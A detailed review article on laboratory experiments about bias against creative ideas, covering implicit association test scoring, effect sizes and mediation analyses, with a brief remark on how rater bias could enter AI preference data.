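# Laboratory experiments on bias against creative ideas, and what they predict for people who rate AI outputs

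## What a creative idea is and how its judges are tested

Bias against creative ideas is a proposed tendency to rate an idea lower because it is new, even among people who say they want new ideas. Psychologists and management researchers study it by asking people to rate ideas, choose between them or predict how they will fare. Much of the current work starts from two short experiments by Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, reported in *The Bias Against Creativity* (2010) and published in *Psychological Science* in 2012. They wanted to explain why companies and scientific institutions praise creativity but routinely reject creative ideas, and why teachers call creativity an aim of education but dislike pupils who show it. They proposed that people sincerely value creativity but also have negative associations with it, which emerge when people feel uncertain.

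Most of these researchers define a creative idea as one that is both novel and useful. Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Evaluating Creativity*, find versions of this definition going back at least seventy years. Novelty is how far an idea departs from what the judge already knows. Researchers either ask people to rate it or count how often the idea appears among everyone's answers. There is usually no such count for usefulness, which the experiments often call practicality, so researchers rely on someone's opinion of whether the idea would work.

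An idea's novelty can make its usefulness harder to judge. Someone looking at a slightly better umbrella can draw on her experience with other umbrellas, but she has no such experience with a new kind of device. The less familiar the device is, the less she knows about whether it works, has hidden faults or can be made reliably. Lee, Chang and Choi (2017), in *Why Reject Creative Ideas?*, define this uncertainty as a person's perception that she cannot predict what will happen, typically because she lacks the information to do so. People find uncertainty unpleasant and try to escape it, and one way to do so is to reject the idea.

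If most untried ideas fail, a judge who expects the next one to fail will usually be right, so caution alone is not a bias. To show bias, experimenters must show that uncertainty unrelated to the idea also lowers the judge's opinion of it. They therefore tend to create uncertainty by other means, such as a lottery for extra pay or a frightening film clip.

How strongly novelty and usefulness compete depends on the material. Several earlier studies found that ideas rated high for novelty tended to be rated low for usefulness. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues had about 110 people rate unusual uses for a table or a shoe, and real proposals for reviving declining cities. People who gave the city proposals higher novelty scores on average also gave them higher usefulness scores (a correlation of .49), while for the tables and shoes there was almost no relation (−.09). These correlations are across raters,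 so differences in how generously people score could produce the positive one on their own. They don't show whether the more novel proposals were also rated more useful.

Their other result matters more for interpreting the experiments on bias. They estimated how much each rater's judgments of novelty and usefulness contributed to that person's creativity rating. The average weight was 0.48 for novelty and 0.08 for usefulness with the tables and shoes, and 0.38 and 0.24 with the city proposals. So when people are asked "how creative is this?", they mostly rate its novelty, regardless of the textbook definition.

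### Disliking, overlooking and misforecasting

A person who turns down a creative idea may have gone wrong in several ways, and researchers often slide from one to another.

A judge may dislike creative things, and the direct way to test this is to ask. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, participants rated words such as "novel" and "inventive", and words such as "functional" and "useful", on a 7-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. These ratings measure explicit attitudes. Because hardly anyone likes to admit to disliking creativity, researchers add indirect tests, most commonly the implicit association test.

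A judge may also like creativity but fail to see it in a particular idea. To test for this, researchers ask her to rate an idea that other people have already judged creative. Mueller and colleagues used a running shoe with nanotechnology that adjusts the thickness of the fabric to cool the foot and reduce blisters. Thirty-six students in a pre-test had rated it 5.82 out of 7 for creativity and 5.85 for practicality. If people whom the experimenter has made uncertain rate the shoe as less creative than a comparison group does, something has interfered with recognition. The pre-test ratings are only the opinions of other students (a stricter method averages the ratings of several expert judges), but the comparison between groups doesn't depend on those ratings being right. A harder problem is that people who have come to like an idea less may rate it lower on every scale, including creativity,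 so a low creativity rating may reflect dislike rather than a failure to recognize creativity.

The remaining failure is misforecasting. A commissioning editor can love originality, see that a manuscript is original, and still wrongly predict that nobody will buy it. Researchers detect this by collecting the forecast and comparing it with how the audience later responds to the idea. No other measure in this field can be checked against such a firm answer. An attitude can't be mistaken in the way a sales forecast can, and someone who dislikes a novel idea that later fails has made no error of judgement. Evidence that people dislike novel ideas is therefore not evidence that they forecast badly, or vice versa.

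### The implicit association test

The implicit association test (IAT) is a sorting task on a computer. Words appear one at a time, and the participant sorts each into its category as fast as possible by pressing a left-hand or right-hand key. There are four categories and only two keys, so in the scored parts of the test each key serves two categories. Researchers assume that people sort faster when the two categories sharing a key already go together in their minds.

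In the version that Mueller and colleagues built, the categories are creativity ("novel", "original"), practicality ("functional", "useful"), good ("sunshine", "cake") and bad ("vomit", "poison"). Lee and colleagues used other words and set out the whole sequence:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (practice) | 20 | practicality | creativity |
| 2 (practice) | 20 | good | bad |
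| 3 | 20 | practicality or good | creativity or bad |
| 4 | 40 | practicality or good | creativity or bad |
| 5 (practice) | 20 | creativity | practicality |
| 6 | 20 | creativity or good | practicality or bad |
| 7 | 40 | creativity or good | practicality or bad |

Half of the participants see creativity paired with "good" before they see it paired with "bad", because people tend to respond faster to whichever pairing comes first (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021, *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*).

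Take an invented participant. She needs 760 milliseconds on average when creativity shares a key with "good" and 700 when it shares a key with "bad". Her reaction times over all these trials have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 400 milliseconds. Her D score is the difference divided by the spread:

D = (760 − 700) / 400 = +0.15

She was quicker when creativity was paired with "bad", so her score is positive, which researchers call an implicit bias against creativity. If the two averages had been swapped, she would have scored −0.15. In the full procedure, researchers first discard any response slower than ten seconds and drop participants who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, since those people were just hitting keys. They then calculate one score for the two 20-trial blocks and another for the two 40-trial blocks, and average them.

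D divides the gap by the spread because slower people produce bigger gaps. If another participant takes exactly twice as long over everything, at 1,520 and 1,400 milliseconds with a spread of 800, the raw gap doubles to 120 milliseconds but D is still +0.15. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) introduced the D score in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, after comparing scoring methods on thousands of tests taken through a public website. Scores from the older methods had correlations of .16 to .30 with a person's general slowness, while scores from the versions of D had correlations of −.01 to .05. Because the spread covers both pairings together, a larger gap also increases the spread, which keeps D between −2 and +2.

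Mueller and colleagues compare the bias against creativity with racial prejudice that people do not acknowledge, which could lead readers to take "implicit" to mean hidden or unconscious. The 2021 guidelines recommend using the word to mean only that a measure is indirect, in that it does not ask participants for their opinion. The same guidelines put the average correlation between two sittings of an IAT at .50. That is high enough for comparing groups, where the noise averages out, but too low to conclude that a particular manager is biased against creativity.

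The choice of words can also distort the result. If the words for one category are harder to sort, people respond to them more slowly, which can make the category look disliked. Random assignment gives some protection because both groups in an experiment sort the same words, so a difference between the groups is easier to trust than the sign of either group's score. Researchers also disagree about whether a score of zero means no preference. For the race version of the test, critics have placed the neutral point about half a standard deviation above zero, and Greenwald and colleagues answer with a pooled analysis of 36 studies that supports zero.

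### What a relative score leaves open

The creativity test compares creativity with practicality, so it cannot measure the attitude to creativity alone. *Moving Beyond the Relative Assessment of Implicit Biases* (O'Shea and Wiers, 2020) uses race to illustrate the general problem. A person who is warm towards one group and neutral towards the other can get the same score as a person who is neutral towards the first and hostile to the second. When an intervention changes the score, the score alone cannot show which attitude changed.

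This ambiguity is central to interpreting the creativity experiments. If a group of uncertain people scores higher than a calm group, uncertainty may have made creativity unpleasant to them, or it may have made practicality more attractive, as a worried traveller may start to value a dull, reliable car without thinking any worse of sports cars. Either change raises D in the same way, but only the first can be called "bias against creativity" without qualification.

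The choice of categories is also odd, because usefulness is half of the definition of a creative idea, yet the test puts "useful" in the opposing category. The words in the creativity category (novel, creative, inventive, original) are nearly all words for novelty. The test therefore comes closer to contrasting novelty with usefulness than creative ideas with uncreative ones.

There is a case for relative scores. O'Shea and Wiers report that, for explicit attitudes, relative questions tend to predict other measures better than separate ratings do. People who select ideas also normally have a limited budget and a safe alternative, so their relative preference may decide the outcome. But researchers can't learn the reason for that preference from a relative score alone.

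### Mouse tracking, effect sizes and mediation

In a mouse-tracking test, the participant clicks a button at the bottom of the screen, two options appear in the upper corners, and she moves the cursor to the one she wants while software records the cursor's position many times a second. A nearly straight path suggests an easy decision. If she chooses the creative option but her path first bends towards the familiar one, researchers infer that the familiar option also attracted her. They measure that attraction as the greatest distance between her path and a straight line, or as the area between the two. The method can detect conflict that isn't visible in the final choice, but researchers can't tell the reason for the conflict from the curve alone, and an average curve may mix gradual bends with a few abrupt changes of mind.

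To compare results from different scales, researchers use standardised effect sizes. The most common, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Statistical significance is different because it depends heavily on the number of participants. In an example from O'Shea and Wiers, a difference in stated warmth towards two racial groups was highly significant among roughly 350,000 people, but d was only about 0.14. Some papers on creativity instead report the share of variance, which is the proportion of all the differences between people that is associated with the experimental condition. With two groups of equal size, a medium effect of d = 0.5 corresponds to only about 6 per cent of the variance.

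Mediation is a claim about how a cause produces its effect. Suppose people in an uncertain group rate an idea 0.60 points lower than people in a calm group, and their D scores are 0.25 higher. Suppose also that, within each group, ratings fall by 0.80 points for each 1.0 increase in D. Implicit bias then accounts for 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 points of the drop, or a third of it, and the other 0.40 arises some other way. To check whether the 0.20 could be due to chance, researchers draw thousands of new samples from their existing participants, recompute the product for each, and see whether the middle 95 per cent of the results excludes zero.

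The second step is weaker because the experimenter assigns uncertainty at random but not D scores. Someone who is tired, or who dislikes gadgets, might score high on the test and rate a high-tech shoe low without one causing the other. Mueller and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both had participants take the IAT before rating the idea, which rules out an effect of the rating on the test but not a shared cause such as tiredness. A mediation result is therefore weaker evidence than the randomised comparison it builds on.

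Companies that build language models pay people, called raters, to compare or score the models' outputs. Records of which of two outputs a rater preferred are called preference data. Developers use these data to train a reward model, which assigns a score to any output, and then use those scores to train the language model. If raters do mark down unusual answers, that tendency would enter the language model's training through the preference data.

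## Choosing among ideas: experiments before 2012

In their acknowledgements, Mueller and colleagues credit the organisational psychologist Barry Staw's 1995 essay "Why no one really wants creativity" with inspiring their experiments. Before they began, other psychologists had already found that students passed over many original ideas when judging them, but nobody had yet tested the effect of making the judges uncertain. These earlier researchers mostly call novelty "originality" and use "feasibility" for how easily someone could carry out an idea.

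### Judging how original an idea is

Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007), in *Idea evaluation*, asked 181 undergraduates to play a manager at an advertising agency. Each student read the emails of six teams, three promoting a health club and three selling spring-break holidays. For each client, one team produced an unoriginal idea, one a moderately original idea and one a highly original idea. A psychologist had written the ideas to fit these three levels, and three other psychologists, rating them from 1 to 5, gave them average scores of 1.2, 3.3 and 4.7. The students rated each idea's originality on a 5-point scale, and the researchers measured how far each rating fell from a preset target of 1.5, 3.0 or 4.5.

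The students missed the target by an average of 1.23 points for the highly original ideas, 0.83 for the middling ones and 0.91 for the unoriginal ones. They tended to rate the highly original ideas too low, which Licuanan and colleagues call a "so what" bias.

Part of this gap comes from the scale. A judge who rates in whole numbers can match 3.0 exactly but will miss 1.5 or 4.5 by at least half a point. A cautious judge who gives every idea a 3 would make no error on the middling ideas and an error of 1.5 on all the others. It is therefore more useful to compare the two ends of the scale, 1.23 against 0.91, which leaves a difference of about a third of a point to explain.

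A bigger worry is that the ideas being rated may not have been as original as the panel thought. Licuanan and colleagues reproduce sample emails from the team behind the highly original health-club campaign, whose main proposals are a discount for people who bring a friend and points towards gift certificates in the club's shop. One team member says a similar offer worked on him at his old club, and another has seen such incentives before. A student who gave that campaign a 3 may have done so because they knew health clubs better than the panel did.

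Licuanan and colleagues also tried to reduce the error. Before rating the ideas, some students wrote a short report on each team's strengths and weaknesses in the originality of its idea, others wrote about the team's overall performance, and the rest wrote nothing. Half the students also had about an hour and a half of training in how creative teams behave. Neither the reports nor the training improved accuracy overall, but some combinations did. Among students without training, the error on highly original ideas was 1.06 for those who wrote about originality and 1.28 for those who wrote nothing. Training brought it to 1.12. Where the emails contained few distractions, the report on originality reduced the error to 0.91.

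The largest error, 1.70, came from untrained students who wrote about performance after reading cluttered exchanges. These exchanges had six correspondents instead of three and included unrelated messages about timesheets and a staff picnic. Each combination of conditions had only 14 to 16 students, so the possible remedies need further testing.

Licuanan and colleagues suggest that judges may not notice how original an idea is, because the features that make it original come to mind less readily than familiar ones. Writing about originality makes judges look for the original features. This explanation differs from the one in Staw's title. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed negative attitudes towards creative people and their work. The experiment can support the idea that judges overlook originality, but it doesn't test whether they dislike it, because the researchers never asked the students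 which ideas they would back.

### Choosing which ideas to back

*Errors in Idea Evaluation* (Blair and Mumford, 2007) examined how people choose between ideas. First, 210 undergraduates at the University of Oklahoma each wrote 15 to 20 proposals for an invented charity that wanted to fund new kinds of project. Four doctoral students scored the proposals on twelve attributes. Another 165 undergraduates then chose the better proposal in each of 72 pairs. In each pair, one proposal scored high on a particular attribute and the other scored low on it. All of the paired proposals had above-average scores for usefulness.

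Blair and Mumford calculated a preference score for each attribute by dividing the number of times judges chose a proposal with that attribute by the number of times such proposals appeared. The overall average was .48.

| Attribute of the proposal | Preference score |
|---|---|
| Fits existing social norms | .57 |
| Brings the desired results quickly | .55 |
| Complex to carry out | .54 |
| Easy to understand | .53 |
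| Benefits many people | .52 |
| Risky | .41 |
| Original | .40 |
| Completely described | .33 |

The judges chose original proposals about two times in five, even though the charity's brief called for new avenues. Blair and Mumford conclude that people have an "undeniable disdain for risky and original ideas", but the scores don't justify a claim that strong. The judges chose completely described proposals even less often, and few readers would conclude from this that they disdain clear description. Blair and Mumford guess that these proposals looked too obvious to need money. The scores also depend on how the pairs were made. The rival proposal in a pair had to score high on at least six attributes, so an original proposal always competed with one that had many other merits. Since the same rule applied to every attribute, the ranking in the table is easier to trust than any score's distance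 from one half.

The students then chose which of the 144 proposals to recommend for funding. Some had 20 minutes and others had no time limit. Some could recommend only five proposals and others any number. Without a time limit, students recommended 5.4 per cent of the original proposals, compared with an average of 7.8 per cent across all attributes. With the time limit, they no longer clearly avoided original proposals and instead avoided easily understood ones. Students who had both the time limit and the five-proposal limit recommended risky proposals slightly more often than average (4.4 against 4.1 per cent). Blair and Mumford infer that people normally screen out risky and original ideas, and that time pressure disrupts this screening.

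The evidence for this is thin. The difference between 4.4 and 4.1 per cent is well within the margin of error. In the paired choices, original proposals did slightly worse under time pressure, scoring .395 against .412. The paper is also inconsistent about the other condition. Its abstract links the acceptance of risky and original ideas to lenient selection, while its results section links the acceptance of risky ideas to strict selection. Later work gives the general idea some support. In two experiments described in the University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas* (2020), people who chose intuitively picked more original ideas than people who deliberated, and their picks were no more useful.

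### Asking for the best idea or the most creative one

People might choose better among their own ideas, which they know well. In *From Quantity to Quality*, a doctoral thesis on brainstorming, Rietzschel (2005) had 55 psychology students spend 15 minutes listing ways to improve teaching in their department and then pick their best idea. He told half of them that a good idea is both original and feasible. A trained rater scored all the ideas without knowing which instructions each student had received.

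The chosen ideas were not reliably more original or more feasible than the student's average idea in any group. Choosing at random would have worked about as well, yet the students rated their certainty of having picked the best idea at 3.75 out of 5. Rietzschel also had some students cross out their weak ideas before choosing, while others marked the promising ones. Crossing out left more ideas to choose from (an average of 10, compared with about 6) but did not improve the final choice.

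One possible reason is that the students and the rater had different things in mind when they judged originality. To check this, Rietzschel had another 85 students rate the same list of 50 teaching ideas, which other students had produced in earlier experiments. Their average ratings agreed closely with those of two trained raters (.87 for originality and .82 for feasibility, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each student also picked four ideas, some before rating the list and some afterwards. Half were asked for the "best" ideas and half for the "most creative". The table gives the trained raters' average scores, out of 5, for each group's picks.

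| Group | Originality | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 ideas on the list | 2.18 | 2.94 |
| "Best", chose before rating | 1.92 | 2.87 |
| "Most creative", chose before rating | 2.61 | 2.85 |
| "Best", chose after rating | 2.00 | 3.13 |
| "Most creative", chose after rating | 2.94 | 2.73 |

Students who had to pick the best ideas chose ones that were less original than the list's average, while students who had to pick creative ideas chose clearly more original ones. The students could therefore tell which ideas were original, so a failure to notice them is a poor explanation for this result, though it may still explain the advertising experiment.

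The students' own accounts of how they chose are consistent with this. Students who said they tried harder to pick the best ideas also tended to say they tried harder to pick feasible ideas (a correlation of .64) and desirable ones, meaning ideas they would like to see happen (.70). They tended to say they tried less hard to pick original ideas (−.40). Students who had to pick creative ideas were also less satisfied with the quality of their selection, at 3.76 out of 5 against 4.27.

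Rietzschel then went back to having students generate ideas and choose one of their own, this time with 102 students. He stressed originality to some and personal experience to others, and he gave some a narrower topic (lectures instead of teaching in general). Both the narrower topic and the stress on originality led students to produce more creative ideas, but only the stress on originality led them to select more creative ones. In 2010, Rietzschel and his supervisors, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe, published a journal article on the selection of ideas.

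### When a preference counts as a bias

Rietzschel explains his results by saying that people see a trade-off between originality and feasibility. They think an original idea is probably hard to carry out and a feasible one is probably ordinary. If nobody tells them which to favour, they favour feasibility.

Choosing an ordinary idea over a more original one can be sensible. Suppose an ordinary proposal has an 80 per cent chance of working and would save each student 10 hours a year, while a more original one has a 20 per cent chance and would save 30 hours. The expected savings are 8 hours and 6 hours, so a judge should choose the ordinary proposal. If the original proposal would save 60 hours, its expected saving rises to 12 hours and the judge should choose it instead. None of the researchers who ran these experiments knew the chances of success or the benefits of the ideas they used,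 so they couldn't tell whether their judges were choosing well.

A commentator in The New Atlantis defends scepticism towards novel ideas in general on similar grounds, arguing that people know from experience that most of those who think they are creative are not. Blair and Mumford also suggest respectable motives for their judges: people who hand out someone else's money may feel that backing a risky proposal is irresponsible, or that they should put a visible social need ahead of an exciting idea.

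Rietzschel's table contains some evidence that the students partly assumed a trade-off between originality and feasibility that the ideas themselves didn't require. Among those who chose before rating the list, the "most creative" group picked much more original ideas than the "best" group (2.61 against 1.92) with almost the same feasibility (2.85 against 2.87). The list therefore contained original ideas that were about as feasible as the ones the "best" group preferred. The "most creative" group's choices were less feasible only among students who had rated every idea first. Rietzschel suspects that these students noticed while rating which ideas were original but hard to carry out, and then chose those because they expected creative ideas to be like that. Still, the "best" group may have passed over the original ideas because they didn't want them for their department, and that wouldn't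 be a mistake.

The trade-off account also fits Blair and Mumford's results badly. Their judges favoured proposals that were complex to carry out, which a judge who cared mainly about feasibility should have avoided. Chan and Schunn (2023), in *The Importance of Separating Appropriateness into Impact and Feasibility*, argue for treating an idea's impact and feasibility as separate qualities. An experimenter who combines them in a single score for practicality can't tell which one judges prefer to novelty.

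To show that judges are biased, an experimenter needs more than their choices, such as a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Licuanan and colleagues used a standard that came from a handful of psychologists, and their example of a highly original campaign shows how unreliable it was. Later researchers found a more reliable one by comparing forecasts for new circus acts with the response of real audiences.

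The other option is to keep the idea and the question the same and change only the judge's circumstances, as Mueller and colleagues did by making judges uncertain about something unrelated. Rietzschel's instructions changed the question, since people can reasonably choose different ideas when asked for the "most creative" and the "best". Blair and Mumford's time limit changed only the judge's circumstances, since a deadline can't make a proposal better or worse, but its effects were too weak and inconsistent to rely on.

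## Uncertainty, fear and the implicit association test: the experiments of 2012 and 2017

### The lottery

Mueller and colleagues used two methods to make people uncertain, the simpler of which was a lottery. They told 28 people that a random draw would decide whether they got extra money, however well they did in the experiment. Another 45 people heard nothing about extra money. A pilot study with 82 participants had confirmed that the prospect of a draw made people feel more uncertain. Both groups filled in a questionnaire on openness to experience (a personality trait that includes curiosity and a taste for new things), took the creativity-practicality IAT, and rated their feelings about creativity words and practicality words on the 7-point scale.

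The people waiting for a draw had an average D score of +0.15, a slight lean towards practicality, while the comparison group averaged −0.23, a somewhat stronger lean towards creativity. The two groups' direct ratings did not differ reliably. Participants as a whole rated the creativity words 5.37 and the practicality words 5.43, both well above the neutral 4.

Mueller and colleagues adjusted these comparisons for openness, because more open people leaned towards creativity on both tests. They don't explain in the main text why one group is so much larger than the other. If each of the 73 people had been assigned by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 per cent of the time. Chance could explain it, and so could a planned imbalance. The researchers could also have dropped some participants, which would matter more.

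The published article has the same figures as the manuscript, including some that can't be right. The explicit score is a person's rating of practicality minus their rating of creativity, so a positive score means a stated preference for practicality. The average for all 73 people is 0.06, but the group averages are 0.02 (lottery) and −0.11 (no lottery), and an overall average can't be higher than both. Weighted by group size, the two give −0.06. Reversing both signs gives +0.06, which matches the reported average. The reversed figures also fit the small negative correlation (−.07) that the article reports between being in the lottery group and explicit bias. Most likely, someone did the subtraction the wrong way round for the group averages.

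The gap is small either way, so the error does not affect the main result. But with the signs corrected, the people waiting for a draw actually spoke slightly better of creativity than the comparison group did, even though their IAT scores were less favourable to it.

### One correct solution or many

Some theorists divide creative problem solving into two stages, in which people first produce many options and then reduce the uncertainty by settling on the best one. In the second experiment, Mueller and colleagues tested their suspicion that this search for a single best answer might itself make people less tolerant of uncertainty, and so turn them against creativity. They had 140 undergraduates write a short essay defending either the statement that every problem has only one correct solution or the statement that every problem has more than one, with half assigned to each. The students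 then took the IAT, rated the words, and rated the running shoe with nanotechnology on a set of words for creativity.

Students who had argued for one solution had an average D score of +0.07, and those who had argued for many had −0.16. The explicit scores were almost identical (0.20 and 0.22). The "one solution" group rated the shoe 5.06 out of 7 for creativity, and the "many solutions" group rated it 5.76. Both averages are at least a full point above the middle of the scale, so most students in both groups evidently thought the shoe was creative but differed over how creative. Mueller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the bias interfered with people's ability to recognize a creative idea.

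There was no neutral essay, so the experiment can't show by itself which essay changed people's minds. Arguing that problems have many solutions comes close to praising originality, and might have made students think more favorably of words like "inventive". The students in the pre-test wrote no essay, and their average of 5.82 was close to that of the "many solutions" group. That suggests the "one solution" essay lowered the ratings, though the comparison is weak because the pre-test used different students at a different time. The "one solution" essay may also have had effects besides making people uncertain. Few people believe that every problem has exactly one solution, so that claim was probably harder to defend, which may have left the writers tired or irritated.

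Mueller and colleagues measured uncertainty with three questions about how uncertain the students felt when judging the shoe. The "one solution" group scored higher (4.36 against 3.87), as intended. If uncertainty produced the bias, the students who felt most uncertain should also have been the most biased, but the table of correlations doesn't support this. Felt uncertainty had practically no relation to the shoe's rating (−.01), and its correlation with implicit bias was slightly negative (−.13). The published correlations also imply a correlation of about −.19 between uncertainty and implicit bias within each essay group, so students who felt less sure about the shoe tended to have slightly more favourable attitudes to creativity on the IAT.

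The essay changed people's scores, but the evidence that it did so through uncertainty is mostly the researchers' reasoning about what such an essay should do. A defender could answer that the theory concerns the motivation to reduce uncertainty, and that some people feel uncertain without minding it. The questions also came after the IAT and asked about a single product, so they may have missed the state of mind the essay produced. These are fair points, but the main cause in the theory is still unmeasured.

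### Fear, anger and happiness

Lee and colleagues tested whether emotions could produce the same effect. They started from the theory that each emotion comes with a typical way of interpreting a situation. Frightened people don't know what is about to happen, while angry people usually think they know what happened and who did it. Both emotions are unpleasant, but only fear involves much uncertainty. If people turn away from creativity after being frightened but not after being angered, unpleasantness can't be the reason.

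The researchers recruited 192 students, two-thirds of them women, from psychology classes at a South Korean university, and told them that the experiment was about attention and creativity. Each student watched one of three short clips. The frightening one came from the horror film *Paranormal Activity 3* and showed a girl controlled by a mysterious power. The clip meant to cause anger was a news report about staff physically abusing children at a daycare centre, and the happy one was a lively wedding scene from the romantic comedy *About Time*. The students then took the IAT and rated the words, some starting with the IAT and others with the ratings. Finally, they judged the creativity of two ideas: self-driving vehicles that communicate with each other to prevent jams and accidents, and roads that generate electricity when people walk on them.

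The average D score was +0.08 after the frightening clip, −0.15 after the news report and −0.20 after the wedding. Explicit attitudes again hardly differed. Lee and colleagues combined the ratings of the two ideas into one score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The frightened students averaged −0.34, the angry ones +0.15 and the happy ones +0.19. The gap between the frightened students and the rest equals roughly half a point on the original 7-point scale.

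Angry and happy students judged creativity in much the same way, which is the most useful result here. The angry students had watched a report about child abuse and were presumably in a worse mood than the happy students, who had watched a wedding. The result therefore counts against the simplest rival explanation of the 2012 results, that anything unpleasant makes people think less of creativity.

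It is less clear that uncertainty set fear apart. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured it. By their own account, emotions differ in several other respects, and fear and anger differ in how much control people feel they have. Frightened people also tend to see danger, so someone who has just watched a horror scene might dislike driverless cars and electrified pavements because they sound hazardous, even though she was asked about creativity. A pleasant but uncertain emotion, such as hope, would have helped to separate these possibilities. Lee and colleagues left it out because they doubted that they could produce it reliably in a laboratory.

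They also tested the clips on only 21 people, seven for each clip. Each clip produced more of its intended emotion than the others did, but also produced other emotions. The news report frightened people more than the wedding did, which probably reduced the difference between fear and anger. The researchers didn't ask the students in the main experiment how they felt, because naming an emotion can change its influence on later judgements.

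Since no group watched a neutral clip, the experiment can't show whether fear turned students against creativity or anger and happiness both turned them towards it. The scores after anger and happiness were close to those of people in the 2012 experiment who weren't told about a lottery, which makes the first explanation more plausible. But the 2017 test used different words with students in another country, so the comparison is only suggestive.

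### How large the effects are

The table converts the results into Cohen's d. The values come from the published averages and standard deviations, without the adjustment for openness.

| Experiment | Comparison | D scores | Effect on implicit bias (d) | Effect on creativity rating (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, lottery | Draw against no draw | +0.15 and −0.23 | 0.76 | No idea to rate |
| 2012, essay | One solution against many | +0.07 and −0.16 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
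| 2017, film clips | Fear against anger | +0.08 and −0.15 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 2017, film clips | Fear against happiness | +0.08 and −0.20 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

These effects are medium to large by the usual conventions, and they agree well with each other given how different the three methods were. An effect of 0.70 on the shoe's rating means that if you pick one student at random from each essay group, the one who argued for many solutions will have given the higher rating about 69 per cent of the time. In each experiment, the chance of getting a difference in implicit bias this large by luck alone is well under 1 per cent, compared with the usual threshold of 5 per cent.

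The samples are small, so the estimates are imprecise. The lottery's effect on implicit bias could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.25 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.5, an experiment with groups of 28 and 45 people would detect it only slightly more than half the time. Small experiments that reach significance also tend to overestimate effects, because only the larger estimates pass the threshold.

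All of these figures describe differences between groups. The term "bias against creativity" also implies that the uncertain people themselves favoured practicality on average, and the evidence for that is much weaker. The lottery group's average D score of +0.15 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.06 to +0.36, which includes zero. The intervals for the "one solution" group and the frightened students also include zero. Pooling the three groups gives an average of about +0.08, with an interval of roughly +0.02 to +0.15. For a person whose response times have a spread of 400 milliseconds, +0.08 is a difference of about 30 milliseconds.

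Mueller and colleagues write that participants in each uncertain group associated words such as "vomit" and "poison" more with creativity than with practicality. That is a strong claim for averages so close to zero, especially since the choice of test words can shift the whole scale slightly. The calmer groups' preference for creativity is easier to establish, and it disappeared when people were uncertain or afraid. Saying that uncertain people lose their implicit preference for creativity fits the data better than the effect's usual name does.

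Even that wording is relative, because all three experiments compared creativity with practicality, so a change in either attitude would change the score. Participants rated each set of words separately, so the explicit ratings could in principle distinguish the two attitudes, but those ratings hardly changed.

### How much of the drop implicit bias explains

Both papers claim that uncertainty lowers an idea's rating through implicit bias. In the essay experiment, students who argued for one solution rated the shoe 0.64 points lower than the other students did, after Mueller and colleagues adjusted for openness and explicit attitudes. When they also adjusted for implicit bias, the gap shrank to 0.56. Implicit bias therefore accounts for 0.08 of the 0.64 points, or an eighth of the effect.

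The published article labels these figures β, for standardised coefficients, while the manuscript labels them B, for coefficients in points on the rating scale. The manuscript must be right, because the raw gap between the groups was 0.70 points, whereas a standardised coefficient would be around −.33, the correlation between the essay and the rating.

Mueller and colleagues give an interval of 0.02 to 0.24 points for the part of the essay's effect on the shoe's rating that runs through implicit bias. The interval excludes zero, which supports their claim of partial mediation. It is equivalent to about 3 to 38 per cent of the total effect. Leaving out the adjustments for openness and explicit attitudes raises the central estimate to about a fifth. On any of these figures, most of the essay's effect on the rating came about in some way that the IAT didn't measure.

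Lee and colleagues found that implicit bias accounted for a larger share of the effect. Fear lowered the combined rating by 0.45, or by 0.27 once they took implicit bias into account, a reduction of 40 per cent. They call this full mediation because the remaining 0.27 was no longer statistically significant (p = .066, where the usual threshold is .05). But 0.27 is still 60 per cent of the original effect, and narrowly missing the threshold does not show that it is zero. Their interval for the part of the effect that runs through implicit bias is 0.07 to 0.37, or about 15 to 82 per cent of the whole.

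They also overstate the 2012 findings, saying that the lottery lowered creativity ratings and did so only through implicit bias. Nobody in the lottery experiment rated an idea. Students in the essay experiment did rate one, and most of the effect on their ratings remained after accounting for implicit bias.

The correlation between implicit bias and creativity rating, −.33 in 2012 and −.43 in 2017, may also come partly from vocabulary that the two tasks share. In the IAT, people sort words such as "novel" and "inventive", and a few minutes later they rate how well similar words describe an idea. Someone who reacts a little differently to those words that day may do so on both tasks. It would have been cleaner to ask people something else about the idea, such as whether they would put money into it.

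### Ratings and rejections

Participants in the three experiments only rated how creative an idea was. They didn't reject ideas, choose between them or allocate a budget. The 2012 article's subtitle, *Why People Desire but Reject Creative Ideas*, and the 2017 title both refer to rejection, but inferring rejection from a lower creativity rating is a guess. The earlier experiments give some reason to doubt it. Rietzschel's students could tell quite well which teaching ideas were original, but still passed over them when picking the best. People can recognize an idea as creative without wanting to carry it out, or want to carry out an idea they don't recognize as creative.

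The students also had no ordinary idea to judge. Mueller and colleagues could have added a conventional running shoe with slightly thicker soles. If the "one solution" group had marked that down by 0.7 points as well, the essay would have made them harsher judges in general, not biased against creative ideas in particular. A bias against creativity should lower the rating of the nanotechnology shoe more than that of the plain one. Neither paper reports such a comparison. The 2012 result rests on a single shoe. Lee and colleagues used two ideas, but how creative a student found one was only weakly related to how creative she found the other (a correlation of .27).

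Another difficulty is that creativity ratings are explicit judgements, which people may adjust. Jack Goncalo, who co-wrote the 2012 article, later worked on this problem with Katz, Mann and colleagues. Their *Implicit impressions of creative people* (2022) used the affect misattribution procedure, in which a person briefly sees a picture and then judges an unrelated, ambiguous symbol. The reaction to the picture tends to affect the judgement of the symbol, so researchers can infer that reaction without asking about the picture. *An inkblot for attitudes* (2005), which introduced the procedure, reports that its scores were strongly related to people's self-reported political attitudes.

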